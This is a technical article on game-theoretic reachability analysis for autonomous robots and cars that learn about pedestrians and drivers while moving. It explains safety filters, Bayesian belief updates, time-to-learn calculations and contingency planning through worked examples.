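# Game-theoretic safety analysis for robots that learn at runtime

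## What the robot must guarantee, and the tools for proving it

Game-theoretic safety analysis is a set of methods from control theory for finding the situations from which a robot can still avoid an accident, however the people and vehicles around it behave. It treats the problem as a contest between the robot and an opponent, which can be any other agent, such as a pedestrian or a driver, and need not be hostile. The analyst assumes the opponent may act in whatever way is worst for the robot, because a guarantee that holds in that case also holds in milder ones. The mathematics goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Robots that work near people complicate the analysis because they do not fully know whom they are dealing with, and they learn more as they move.

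### A person crossing the road

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) centers on a simple traffic scene in which a person crosses the road ahead of an autonomous car. The car can see where the person is but does not know whether they are on foot or riding a Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter. Game theorists call this kind of unknown fact the opponent's type.

The type matters because each type of opponent has its own control set, which is the range of actions open to an agent. In the example, a pedestrian's speed across the road lies between −2 and 2 m/s, and a rider's between −8 and 0 m/s. The sign gives the direction, so a rider can cross quickly one way or stand still but cannot reverse. Either can also drift along the road at up to 0.75 m/s.

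A small calculation, with illustrative numbers that are not from the paper, shows how much extra distance the uncertainty requires. Suppose the car needs 2 s to clear the line along which the person is crossing, the person stands on the side from which negative speeds lead towards the car, and the width of both can be ignored. In 2 s a pedestrian covers at most 4 m and a rider at most 16 m, so the car may go if a pedestrian is more than 4 m away or a rider more than 16 m. If the car never learns which it is facing, it must always wait for the 16 m gap. On the other side of the car's path, a rider cannot approach at all but a pedestrian still can, so a car that doesn't know which it is facing needs the 4 m gap.

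On a busy street a gap of 16 m may never open, in which case the car waits indefinitely. Roboticists call this the freezing-robot problem, and it is an old one. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes prototype cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. The problem is worse in a crowd, because the cautious predictions for each passer-by together cover every path the robot might take. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot with perfect predictions of everyone's path can still freeze if it has no model of how people and robots make room for each other. Learning the opponent's type can therefore remove only the part of the problem that comes from not knowing the type.

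### States, failures and margins

The physical state $x$ consists of the numbers that describe where all the agents are and how they are moving. The road example uses seven, five for the car and two for the person. A function $f$ gives the next state from the current one, the robot's action $u^e$ ("e" for "ego", the field's word for the robot under study) and the opponent's action $u^o$. Hu and colleagues also include a bounded random disturbance, which they treat as if the opponent chose it.

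The failure set contains the physical states that the robot must never enter. For the car, these are collisions with the person and positions off the road. The target set contains the states the robot is trying to reach, which for the car are positions at least 85 m along the road. Analysts describe each set with a margin function, which varies smoothly with the state. The failure margin $g(x)$ is negative inside the failure set and non-negative outside it; a common choice is the signed distance to the failure set. The target margin $\ell(x)$ is non-negative exactly when the robot is in the target set.

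Isaacs explained why the outcome of a pursuit game should be a number instead of a yes or no. Knowing only whether the pursuer catches the evader gives little guidance on how to play, whereas the closest distance the pursuer reaches can take a range of values. The strategies that are best for the game scored by distance are also best for the game of capture or escape, and the distance game is much easier to compute with.

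The robot must guarantee that it can stay out of the failure set at every future step, for every sequence of actions the opponent's control set permits. The states from which it can do so form the safe set. A drone flying towards a wall too fast to turn is outside the safe set even though it has not crashed yet, because no action can save it. The guarantee holds only for actions within the assumed control sets. If those sets limit pedestrians to speeds below 3 m/s, the proof does not cover a pedestrian who sprints at 3 m/s.

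### The Isaacs equation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the standard method for finding the safe set. It starts from the failures and works backwards to the states that lead to them. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the example of two aircraft. Failure means coming within five miles of each other, and the computation finds every earlier configuration from which one aircraft could force that outcome despite the other's best efforts. In continuous time the method requires solving a partial differential equation. Robots decide at fixed intervals, though, and for them a discrete version suffices. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, writes it as

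$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\,g(x),\ \max_{u^e}\ \min_{u^o}\ V\big(f(x,u^e,u^o)\big)\Big\}.$$

$V$ is the value function. $V(x)$ is the largest margin that the robot can be certain of never dropping below, starting from $x$. The equation is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $f(x,u^e,u^o)$ is the state one step later, and $V$ of that state is the margin the robot can still secure from there.
- The minimum over $u^o$ picks the opponent's most damaging reply to the robot's action.
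- The maximum over $u^e$ picks the robot's best action, with that reply taken into account.
- The outer minimum compares the result with the margin at this moment. A collision now makes $V(x)$ negative however pleasant the future would have been.

$V$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the usual method is to work backwards in time. $V$ equals $g$ at the last step, and each application of the equation gives $V$ one step earlier. This repeats until the values stop changing.

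This procedure gives the 16 m rule. Suppose a car has committed to crossing and has two steps of 1 s left, and let the margin be the person's distance $d$ from the car's path. At the end the value is $d$. A rider can close 8 m in one step, so the value is $d-8$ one step before the end and $d-16$ two steps before, which is non-negative exactly when the rider is at least 16 m away. For a pedestrian, the same two steps give $d-4$. The maximum has no effect here because the committed car has no choices. If the car could also wait at a spot the person cannot reach, the maximum would select whichever of waiting and going guaranteed the larger margin.

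A rider at exactly 16 m has value zero and counts as safe, because failure requires a margin below zero. For continuous time, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, constructed examples in which published theorems misclassify states of value zero. They add that practitioners have no immediate reason to worry.

The order of the maximum and the minimum matters in practice. Suppose that a car can pass a person on the left or the right, that the person can step either way, and that they collide if both pick the same side. The car can guarantee that it avoids a collision only if it chooses second. The Isaacs equation gives the opponent the second move, which Bansal and colleagues call an instantaneous informational advantage. Real pedestrians don't react instantly to a steering command, but they might happen to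 make the worst possible move for the command the car has just issued, and a guarantee has to cover that case. The opponent still cannot react to actions that the robot has yet to take.

### Getting somewhere as well

The equation above has an awkward solution: a robot can often stay safe by never moving. To rule this out, researchers add the target set and ask for a policy that reaches it without failing on the way. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, spell out the score behind this version. For each moment at which the robot might declare itself finished, take the smaller of two numbers, the target margin at that moment and the lowest failure margin up to then. The score of the whole trajectory is the best such result over all moments. It is non-negative only if the robot enters the target set at some point and has not failed before. The matching Isaacs equation has one extra term:

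$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\,g(x),\ \max\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u^e}\ \min_{u^o}\ V\big(f(x,u^e,u^o)\big)\big\}\Big\}.$$

With the new maximum, the robot can either stop and take its current target margin or continue and take the value it can guarantee later. The states where this $V$ is non-negative form the reach-avoid set, the kind of safe set that Hu and colleagues compute for the car.

The reach-avoid set contains the states from which the robot can reach the target while staying safe along the way. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is not simply the overlap between the states from which the robot can stay safe forever and those from which it can reach the target. From some states in the overlap, the robot can do either but not both, because the two goals require incompatible actions. The reach-avoid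 set also includes states outside the overlap, from which the robot can reach the target safely but cannot stay safe forever. The proof therefore guarantees safety only until the robot reaches the target. If a designer places the target just short of an unavoidable crash, the proof still holds even though the robot will crash afterward.

### From the value function to a safety filter

A value function gives both the set of safe states and a policy for staying safe, which is to take the action that attains the maximum at each step. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the safe set for a car on a race track. They found that it shrinks inwards from the track's edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

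A robot usually has to perform a task as well as stay safe, so engineers typically leave a task policy in charge and add a safety filter, a monitor that overrides the task policy when safety would otherwise be lost. At each step the filter takes the task policy's proposed action, finds the opponent's worst reply, and looks up the value of the state that would follow. If that value is non-negative, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the safest action. This can continue indefinitely because, from any state with non-negative value, at least one action leads to another such state whatever the opponent does. If the value function is exact, the filter is also as permissive as possible, because it blocks only actions after which the opponent could force a failure.

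The approach has practical drawbacks. If the task policy keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set, the filter switches on and off and the robot moves jerkily. The filter also has no model of the task. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the robot's progress still depends on the underlying controller. Computing the value function on a grid is practical only for systems with up to about six state variables.

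The result depends heavily on the control set used in the minimum over $u^o$. For the person in the road, the robot has to choose this set without knowing the person's type.

### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

The robot does have evidence about the type, and it keeps track of it with a belief, the probabilities it currently gives to the possible types. The rule that turns the present belief and a new observation into the next belief is the learning dynamics. In the road example this is Bayes' rule. Multiply the present probability of each type by how likely that type was to produce the observed action, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

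$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\ \propto\ P(u^o_t\mid x_t;\theta)\; b_t(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the type and $b_t(\theta)$ its probability at step $t$. Hu and colleagues take the likelihood $P$ to be a bell curve centred on the middle of each type's control set, which means a crossing speed of 0 m/s for a pedestrian and −4 m/s for a rider.

This example update uses an illustrative standard deviation of 2 m/s. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each type and sees the person move at −1 m/s, which is 1 m/s from the pedestrian's centre and 3 m/s from the rider's. The relative likelihoods are $e^{-1/8}\approx 0.88$ and $e^{-9/8}\approx 0.32$, so after rescaling, the belief in "pedestrian" rises to 0.73. A second identical observation would raise it to 0.88. Some speeds are much more informative than others. If the person instead moves at −2 m/s, which is equally far from both centres, the belief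 stays at 0.5 for as long as they keep that speed.

### What the standard analysis leaves out

The Isaacs equation predicts how bodies will move but not how the robot's belief will change. Hu and colleagues object that existing safety methods hold the robot's knowledge constant over the period they examine. For example, a robot that now predicts a driver will stay in lane computes a controller for a driver who always stays in lane. This makes the robot too cautious or too bold, depending on which control set the designer fixes.

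The cautious choice is a robust policy, which guards against every type at every step. Suppose the person starts 10 m from the path of the earlier car that needs 2 s, then steps back at 1 m/s for one second. No rider can do that, so the person is a pedestrian and a gap of 4 m would now be enough. The robust car still requires 16 m, because it guards against someone who steps back and then charges at 8 m/s, which neither type can do. In a simulation by Hu and colleagues, the person moved to the middle of the road, and the robust car stopped and failed to get past within the 10 s allowed.

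Larger tests support the same conclusion. Hu ran 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause failures. A filter that used only physical states completed the task in 37.6% of them, while one that also used the robot's belief completed it in 99.8%. The physical filter also stayed safe in fewer trials, 77.7% against 94.3%, but this difference is weaker evidence for including belief because both filters were neural-network approximations. On a smaller version of the problem, which Hu and colleagues could solve accurately on a grid, the robust policy was slow but never failed.

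The bold choice is a most-likely-type policy, which guards only against the type that currently has the highest probability. Suppose the car has made the single observation at −1 m/s, gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.73, and sees the person 10 m away. It goes, because 10 m is more than the 4 m threshold for a pedestrian. But the car also gives more than a one in four chance that the person is a rider, who could cover the 10 m in 1.25 s. One observation at −8 m/s would push the belief in "pedestrian" below 1%, but by then the car may be unable to stop.

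Hu and colleagues produced a crash of this kind in simulation. In a deliberately harsh test, they gave the car a prior of 0.92 that the person would not cross, then let the person act adversarially, including in ways to which the car's belief assigned very low probability. The car that planned for the most likely type of person took no precautions until its belief shifted, and it hit the person 6.2 s into the run. The car's learning worked, but its safety analysis didn't account for how long the learning would take. Hu and colleagues account for this by including the car's belief in the state of the game between robot and opponent.

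## Deciding how much of the robot's learning to model

Putting the belief into the state accounts for learning most fully, but it also takes the most computation. In the road example, it adds an eighth number to a state that is already too large for a grid. Engineers therefore have good reason to try a less demanding method first. The options range from ignoring learning to modelling every belief the robot might come to hold.

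### Working from the present estimate

The robust policy does not account for learning, which makes it slow but safe as long as the control sets are right. The most-likely-type policy treats the current estimate as certain, so its car hit a person who was predicted not to cross.

A contingency policy is less extreme. It drops only the types whose current probability is below a threshold and guards against the rest. This helps only if the true type has not been dropped. In the test that ended in that crash, Hu and colleagues gave the car nine possible destinations for the person, and every one except "not crossing" had a prior probability of only 0.01. The threshold was 0.05, so the contingency car initially planned only for "not crossing". It hit the person after 6.7 s, half a second later than the most-likely-type car did. Hu and colleagues blame the biased prior, because their contingency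 baseline never restored the destinations it ruled out at the start.

### Recomputing the safe set when the estimate changes

An obvious repair is to compute a new safe set whenever the estimate changes. Solving the Isaacs equation takes too long to do this on the move, so Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, do the work in advance. They take the quantity that may change, call it $\beta$, and append it to the state as a "virtual" state with zero dynamics:

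$$\dot x=f(x,u,d;\beta),\qquad \dot\beta=0,$$

where $u$ is the robot's control and $d$ the disturbance or opponent. A single offline computation then gives a value function $V(x;\beta)$, which contains a separate safe set for every value of $\beta$. At runtime the robot inserts the latest $\beta$ and reads off the set that applies. The extra dimensions would defeat a grid, so Borquez and colleagues train a neural network to satisfy the continuous-time Isaacs equation at randomly sampled states, times and parameters. For their simplest example the training took an hour and a quarter on one graphics card.

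In that example, one vehicle pursues another, both moving at 0.75 m/s, and they collide if they come within 0.25 m of each other. The pursuer can turn at up to 3 rad/s and the evader at up to 5 rad/s, until an engine fault cuts the evader's limit to 2.5 rad/s. A controller that still used the old safe set kept heading towards its goal and collided. The controller with the updated set began evading at once and narrowly escaped.

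The escape also shows the weakness of the method. When the fault occurred, the evader was already outside the new safe set, so the pursuer could have forced a collision if the fault had lasted. The evader survived because its engine recovered in time.

The same thing can happen when $\beta$ describes what the robot thinks about a person. In another simulation, $\beta$ is the robot's confidence that a person is walking straight to a known goal. When the person swerves around an obstacle missing from the robot's model, the confidence drops, the region the person might reach expands, and the robot steers away. The robot had enough room here, but the method doesn't ensure that it will, because setting $\dot\beta=0$ means assuming the confidence will never drop. In the road example, a car already crossing under the 4 m rule for pedestrians may detect a fast movement that brings back the 16 m rule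 too late for the car to obey it. Borquez and colleagues also give no formal guarantee that the network's safe sets are correct.

### When the robot is learning its own dynamics

Some robots learn about themselves instead of about other agents. A quadrotor's designer, for example, may have only a rough model of how it flies. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) writes the motion as $\dot x=f(x,u,d(x))$, where $f$ is known and $d(x)$ is an unknown function that covers everything the model leaves out. The framework estimates $d$ with a Gaussian process, a method that fits a function to measurements and gives an error bar at every point. The error bars define a set $\hat{\mathcal D}(x)$ of plausible disturbances at each state, and the safety analysis lets an adversary choose the worst disturbance in that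 set. As measurements come in, the robot recomputes the error bars and the safe set, which can grow where the initial error bars were too cautious.

The guarantee depends on the true disturbance staying inside the error bars, so Fisac and colleagues also monitor whether it does. They prove that if the disturbance now lies a distance $m$ inside the edge of its set, the set will remain valid for at least

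$$\Delta t=\frac{m}{(L_d+L_{\hat{\mathcal D}})\,C_f},$$

where $L_d$ and $L_{\hat{\mathcal D}}$ limit how sharply the disturbance and the set vary from one state to the next, and $C_f$ limits how fast the state can move. As $m$ shrinks, the time for which the robot can trust its model shrinks too. Their filter therefore takes over in two situations: at the edge of the safe set, and when new measurements undermine confidence in the model. They tested it on a small quadrotor learning to fly up and down near the ground. When they switched on a fan that the quadrotor had never encountered, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the vehicle out of the disturbed air. Without this check, even a robust safety policy could let it hit the ground.

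Researchers are still building safe sets from Gaussian processes, as in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026). The approach applies only partly to people, because Fisac and colleagues assume that the disturbance is a fixed function of the state, whereas a person can behave differently each time at the same spot.

### Planning to branch once the type is known

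A robot can also count on learning the type soon and plan accordingly. In contingency planning, which Hardy and Campbell applied to road vehicles in 2013, the robot plans one path up to a branching time $t_b$ and a separate continuation for each type after that. (The contingency policy above shares the name, but it has no branching time.) Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, write the cost of such a plan as

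$$J_{\text{share}}\big(x^{0:t_b}\big)+\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,J_{\text{cont}}\big(x^{t_b+1:N},\theta\big).$$

$J_{\text{share}}$ penalises collisions with every type's predicted path. $J_{\text{cont}}$ penalises only collisions with the predicted path of that branch's type, weighted by the type's current probability. The robot is therefore cautious until $t_b$ and efficient afterwards.

The plan is safe only if the robot knows the other agent's type by $t_b$. If $t_b$ is too early, the robot reaches the fork still unsure, and may be somewhere from which no single path is safe against everything the other agent could plausibly do. If $t_b$ is too late, the robot loses most of the benefit of branching. Designers used to choose $t_b$ by rule of thumb.

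### Steering so as to learn

Branching plans wait for the information to arrive, but a robot can also act to obtain it. A car that wants to overtake can drift towards the gap and see whether the other driver makes room. Control theorists call this dual control, a term that goes back to Alexander Feldbaum's work of 1960, because each action both moves the robot and changes what it knows. Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, apply it to driving. The ideal dual controller solves

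$$V_k(x,b)=\min_{u^e}\Big\{c(x,u^e)+\mathbb E\big[V_{k+1}(x',b')\big]\Big\},$$

where $c$ is the cost of the present step, $x'$ and $b'$ are the next physical state and belief, and $V_k$ is the expected cost from step $k$ onwards. Since $b'$ is inside the expectation, an action that will sharpen the belief gets credit for the cheaper driving that this allows later. The robot therefore probes only as far as probing pays. Earlier planners added a separate reward for gaining information, which the designer then had to tune.

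The exact equation is intractable for all but the simplest problems, so Hu, Isele and colleagues approximate it with a tree of sampled scenarios. They update the belief as the robot would for the first few steps of each branch, then stop anticipating new observations.

This equation averages over the opponent's behavior, whereas the Isaacs equation takes the worst case, so a dual controller can still crash when someone does something unlikely. In simulations of a car meeting a pedestrian at an intersection, the dual planner did better than the alternatives but still had collisions, at a rate below 15%. Hu, Isele and colleagues therefore add a shield (a safety filter). They also have the planner predict when the shield will override it, because emergency overrides hurt performance. This prediction step comes from *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021), which assumed that the other agent ignores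 the robot. The newer planner models the agent's response.

The shielded planner had no collisions in 50 simulated highway drives, and its cost was about 19% lower than that of an unshielded dual planner tuned until it stopped crashing. At the intersection, its cost was 25% lower. In a test that replayed 50 recorded human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with every planner shielded, the full method had an average cost of 1.09, compared with 1.35 for the dual planner that did not predict overrides and 1.81 for a planner that did not anticipate its own learning. This test probably understates the benefit, because a replayed driver can't respond to probing. On a track with one-tenth-scale cars, a planner that learned only passively stayed stuck behind a car that would have let it pass, while the dual planner overtook.

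In this design, learning makes the driving more efficient but does not change what counts as safe. Hu, Isele and colleagues define the shield's safe set to account for every action in the other agent's full control set, whatever the robot believes. With such a shield, the car in the road example would still have to stay 16 m from someone it was 99.9% sure was on foot.

### Hidden road users

In one special case, researchers had already put learning inside the safety game. A car about to overtake a truck on a two-way road can't see whether anyone is coming. The usual safe approach is to assume a road user will emerge from the hidden area at top speed and avoid everywhere it could reach, but that region grows quickly with the planning horizon. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) takes into account that the car will eventually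 see the other road user and can react then.

The analysis splits the game at the moment of detection and solves the later part first. After detection, the car and the previously hidden agent can see each other, and a standard pursuit game gives the capture basin, the set of positions from which the agent could force a collision. Before detection, the agent can see the car but the car can't see it, so the analysis lets the agent respond to the car's planned trajectory with the path that is worst for the car. The agent wins only by entering the capture basin unseen, so the planner checks every point along the trajectory and rejects the trajectory if an undetected agent could be in the basin by then. A car that follows this rule can slow down, edge out to look past the truck, and overtake if the lane is clear.

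The problem is manageable because the car learns only when another agent comes into view, which that agent can delay but not fake. Learning an agent's type is harder to model, because a rider who moves slowly looks like a pedestrian. The method also models strategic interaction with only one hidden agent at a time, and the car avoids the full region that any others could reach.

### The learning algorithm as a dynamical system

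To do the same for an unknown type, the analyst has to predict how the belief will change under every way the opponent might act. The step that made this possible was to notice that a learning algorithm already has the form control theory requires. A dynamical system is a rule that turns a present state and an input into the next state. In a learning algorithm, the state is the current estimate $\hat\theta$ and the input is the behavior the robot observes. Bajcsy and colleagues stack this rule on top of the rule for the person's motion:

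$$z_{t+1}=\begin{bmatrix}x^o_{t+1}\\ \hat\theta_{t+1}\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}f_H(x^o_t,u^o_t)\\ f_L(\hat\theta_t,x^o_t,u^o_t)\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $x^o$ is the person's physical state, $f_H$ gives their motion and $f_L$ gives the learning dynamics. The person's action $u^o$ appears in both rows because a step across the road changes both the person's position and the robot's belief about them.

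For a Bayesian robot, the estimate is the belief and $f_L$ is Bayes' rule. With two types, one number describes the whole belief.

The road example becomes very simple in this form. Keep the illustrative standard deviation of 2 m/s, and let $\lambda$ be the logarithm of the odds that the person is a pedestrian rather than a rider. Let the robot observe the crossing speed $v$ once a second, and let $d$ be the person's distance from the car's path in metres. Bayes' rule then reduces to addition:

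$$d_{t+1}=d_t+v_t,\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+v_t+2.$$

A pedestrian who starts 10 m away and approaches at 1 m/s ($v=-1$) is 7 m away after three seconds. By then $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 3, which is a belief of 0.95 in "pedestrian". One who approaches at 2 m/s is only 4 m away after three seconds, and the belief is still 0.5. An analysis that tracks only $d$ or only $\lambda$ would miss this combination of a short distance and an uncertain belief.

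Many robots learn by gradient steps instead. Suppose the robot wants to know how strongly a person cares about reaching a goal and how strongly about keeping clear of obstacles, and describes these preferences with weights $\hat\theta$. Let $Q(x^o,u^o;\hat\theta)$ be the long-run reward that a person with those weights would expect from an action, and assume that people choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. After each observation the robot adjusts the weights to make the observed action more likely:

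$$f_L(\hat\theta_t,x^o_t,u^o_t)=\hat\theta_t+\alpha\Big(\nabla_{\hat\theta}Q(x^o_t,u^o_t;\hat\theta_t)-\mathbb E_{u\sim P(\cdot\mid x^o_t;\hat\theta_t)}\big[\nabla_{\hat\theta}Q(x^o_t,u;\hat\theta_t)\big]\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$. The bracket compares the action the robot saw with the average action it expected, so an observation that matches the expectation leaves the weights unchanged.

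With either learner, running reachability analysis forwards from the current estimate gives every estimate the robot could hold in a few seconds, and running it backwards from a desired estimate gives the time needed to reach it. The amount of computation grows with the number of types, since a belief over nine destinations adds eight dimensions. Bajcsy and colleagues keep to problems with only one or two unknown numbers.

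### Predicting where a person could go

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, run the computation forwards to predict where a person might walk. At each joint state they permit only the actions that are likely enough under the belief at that point:

$$\mathcal U(z)=\Big\{u^o:\ \sum_\theta P(u^o\mid x^o;\theta)\,b(\theta)\ \ge\ \delta\Big\}.$$

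The method computes the belief-augmented forward reachable set, which contains every joint state that some sequence of permitted actions can produce from the person's current position and the robot's current belief. Dropping the belief from each joint state leaves the places where the person could be, and the robot plans its path around those.

They work in continuous time, where the belief follows

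$$\dot b=\gamma\,(b^{+}-b)+k(b).$$

Here $b^{+}$ is the belief Bayes' rule would give after an observation, $\gamma$ is how often observations arrive, and $k$ accounts for the possibility that the person changes their mind.

The method lies between two older kinds of predictor. A worst-case predictor permits every physically possible action. It never misses a position the person could reach, but the region it returns is so large that the robot can hardly move. A Bayesian predictor computes a probability for every future position and discards the unlikely ones, which gives a small region when the model is good. But it multiplies the probabilities of successive actions, so a series of fairly ordinary actions can lead to a position with a very low probability. For example, five actions with probability 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 0.2%. The belief-augmented set keeps that sequence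 as long as $\delta$ is below 0.3, because Bansal and colleagues use the probabilities only to decide whether each action is permitted.

In their example, a person walks through a room. The robot's model contains two goals, but the person heads for a point midway between them. The Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the straight path, and the robot that relied on it collided with the person in simulation. With the belief-augmented set, walking straight ahead still counted as likely enough, so the robot left room and passed safely. The team repeated the demonstration with a small wheeled robot and a human participant. These few chosen scenes don't measure a failure rate, but they do isolate the reason for the difference.

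The predicted region is guaranteed to contain every position the person can reach through actions that are likely under their true type, provided all of those actions are also likely under the robot's current belief, with the same threshold $\delta$ for both. The belief doesn't have to be accurate as long as it separates the likely actions from the unlikely ones.

The choice of $\delta$ matters more than it first appears, because the threshold and the belief affect each other. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 on the first goal. With a high $\delta$ the computation permits only actions that lead towards that goal. Those actions push the predicted belief further towards it, which then rules out still more of the alternatives. With $\delta=0.1$, actions towards both goals survive and the predicted belief can move either way. A designer who sets the threshold too high therefore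 gets a prediction that confirms itself. (*Deception Game* applies its threshold to whole types instead of single actions, through what its authors call the inferred control bound.)

### Best-case and worst-case time-to-learn

Running the computation backwards gives the number that contingency planning was missing. Bajcsy and colleagues define the time-to-learn as the time the robot needs to reach a chosen level of confidence, usually 90%, in the true type $\theta^*$. It depends on what the person does in the meantime, so they compute two versions. In the best case the person behaves as informatively as possible, and in the worst case as uninformatively as possible. For the worst case, the calculation is equivalent to

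$$T(z)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } b(\theta^*)\ge 0.9,\\[2pt] \Delta t+\max\limits_{u^o\in\,\mathcal U^*} T(z') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \mathcal U^*=\{u^o: P(u^o\mid x^o;\theta^*)\ge\delta\},$$

where $z'$ is the joint state after the action $u^o$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between observations. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the best case.

The road example shows why the restriction to $\mathcal U^*$ is essential. Confidence of 90% in "pedestrian" means log-odds of about 2.2. Starting from even odds, a pedestrian who moves away from the car at 1 m/s adds 3 to the log-odds each second, so the car reaches 90% confidence after one observation. A pedestrian who approaches at 1 m/s adds only 1 each second, so the car needs three observations. If the pedestrian approaches at 2 m/s, the log-odds don't change and the car never reaches 90%. If the analysis permits every action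 a pedestrian can take, the worst-case time is infinite and useless for planning. If it permits only speeds within 1 m/s of the pedestrian's average, the worst case is 3 s, or 5 s with a poor prior of 0.1 in "pedestrian". Any worst-case time-to-learn therefore depends on a judgement about how unusually a person can behave and still count as their type.

In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a robot has to tell whether a person is walking straight ahead, with small deviations, or moving at random. It initially assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the person walking straight. If the person does walk straight, the robot needs between 3.2 s and 11.2 s to reach 90% confidence. It takes longest when the person walks steadily at 15 degrees to the expected line, the least likely heading that the threshold still permits.

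When the type is unknown, the robot must repeat the calculation for each candidate type and plan for the longest of the worst-case times. Bajcsy and colleagues take this maximum. The 2019 paper uses a minimum instead, which looks like a mistake because it also recommends guarding against both types until the robot is guaranteed to know which one is correct.

### An experiment at an intersection

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the idea in simulation on a left turn at an intersection without signals. A human-driven car approaches from the opposite direction, at 6 m/s in the model, and will either go straight or turn left. They compared three planners: one that guarded against both possibilities throughout, one that branched at a guessed time of 0.33 s, and one that branched at the worst-case time-to-learn. They varied the cars' starting speeds, the driver's true goal and the robot's prior. The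 table gives averages with standard deviations in brackets. A negative gap means the cars overlapped.

| Planner | Prior | Smallest gap between cars (m) | Final distance from goal (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against both throughout | not used | 0.73 (0.95) | 6.88 (1.14) |
| Branch at 0.33 s | correct | 0.19 (0.21) | 5.13 (1.89) |
| Branch at 0.33 s | uniform | −0.76 (1.19) | 6.10 (0.79) |
| Branch at 0.33 s | incorrect | −1.55 (0.99) | 5.13 (1.89) |
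| Branch at worst-case time-to-learn | correct | 0.58 (0.77) | 2.33 (2.29) |
| Branch at worst-case time-to-learn | uniform | 0.55 (0.77) | 3.42 (3.13) |
| Branch at worst-case time-to-learn | incorrect | 0.54 (0.88) | 5.25 (2.88) |

With a uniform prior, branching at the guessed time led on average to a collision. Branching at the worst-case time-to-learn kept an average gap of 0.55 m, not much less than the fully cautious planner's 0.73 m, and brought the car to within 3.42 m of its goal instead of 6.88 m. A wrong prior made the car slower when the planner waited for the worst-case time-to-learn, but hardly changed the gap. With the guessed time, the gap depended almost entirely on whether the prior was right.

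The averages don't prove that the computed time was safe in every run. The standard deviations are larger than the average gaps, including for the cautious planner, so some runs may have ended in contact. The "worst case" was also mild, because the simulated driver had only three steering actions and the calculation permitted only those with a probability of at least 0.27 under the driver's true goal. A hesitant or erratic driver could leave the robot uncertain for longer. The 0.33 s value is just one guess, which Bajcsy and colleagues chose to show what an uninformed choice can do. They present their calculation as an addition to contingency planning.

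### What else the learning time depends on

The best-case time is useful when the robot's model of a person may be wrong. Some robots track how well their model explains what they see, and make wider predictions when it explains it poorly. Bajcsy and colleagues computed how quickly such a robot could notice that a person in a bookshop was not heading for the door, as the model assumed. Even if the person behaved in the most revealing way possible, this took from 0.9 s to 2.72 s, depending on where they started. It was faster in the open space near the door, where a person can walk directly away from the door, than in a cramped corner, where every collision-free move is consistent with both heading for the door and going elsewhere. At the modelled walking speed of 0.6 m/s, a person covers about 1.6 m in 2.72 s, so the robot should leave more room in tight spaces than in open ones.

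How long the gradient learner takes depends heavily on its starting estimate. The robot in this example had to learn a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1, where a low value describes a person who mainly wants to reach the goal and a high value describes one who mainly avoids obstacles. Starting from $w=0.9$, the robot needed at least 4.7 s to learn that the person's true weight was $w=0.1$. Starting from $w=0.25$, it could learn any other value in under 2.2 s. With an observation every quarter of a second, these times correspond to about 19 and 9 observations.

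The reason is the room's layout. Obstacles blocked the person's direct path, so even someone intent on reaching the goal had to start by walking around them, which looks the same as wanting to avoid them. A robot that already expects people to avoid obstacles gets little evidence against this until the person has passed them. These are best-case times, so the robot could take longer to work out what a less helpful person wants, whichever initial value it starts from. Still, a designer can run the calculation before deployment and choose a better initial value without giving anything up.

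### A robot that only watches

In the analyses by Bansal, Bajcsy and their colleagues, the joint dynamics take the person's action as their only input and omit the robot's own action $u^e$, so they can't represent the robot influencing what it learns. Bajcsy and colleagues' car calculates how long it may have to wait and then plans a path around that wait. It can't consider whether creeping forward would make the other driver show their intention sooner, or whether changing lanes would make the two types easier to tell apart. The calculation also leaves out people's reactions to the robot, so it treats a driver who would give way only if the car nosed out the same as one who would never give way.

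The worst case in these calculations also differs from the worst case for safety. The person who maximises the time-to-learn is only trying to stay ambiguous, and may do so at a harmless distance. The dangerous pedestrian in the road example approaches at 2 m/s, using the ambiguity to get close. To find that behavior, the analyst has to score the opponent on collisions and let the robot respond at every step. The dual controller of Hu, Isele and colleagues lets the robot's actions shape its belief, but it averages over what the other agent might do and relies on a shield, which ignores the belief, to handle the worst case.

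## Setting up the game over physical states and beliefs

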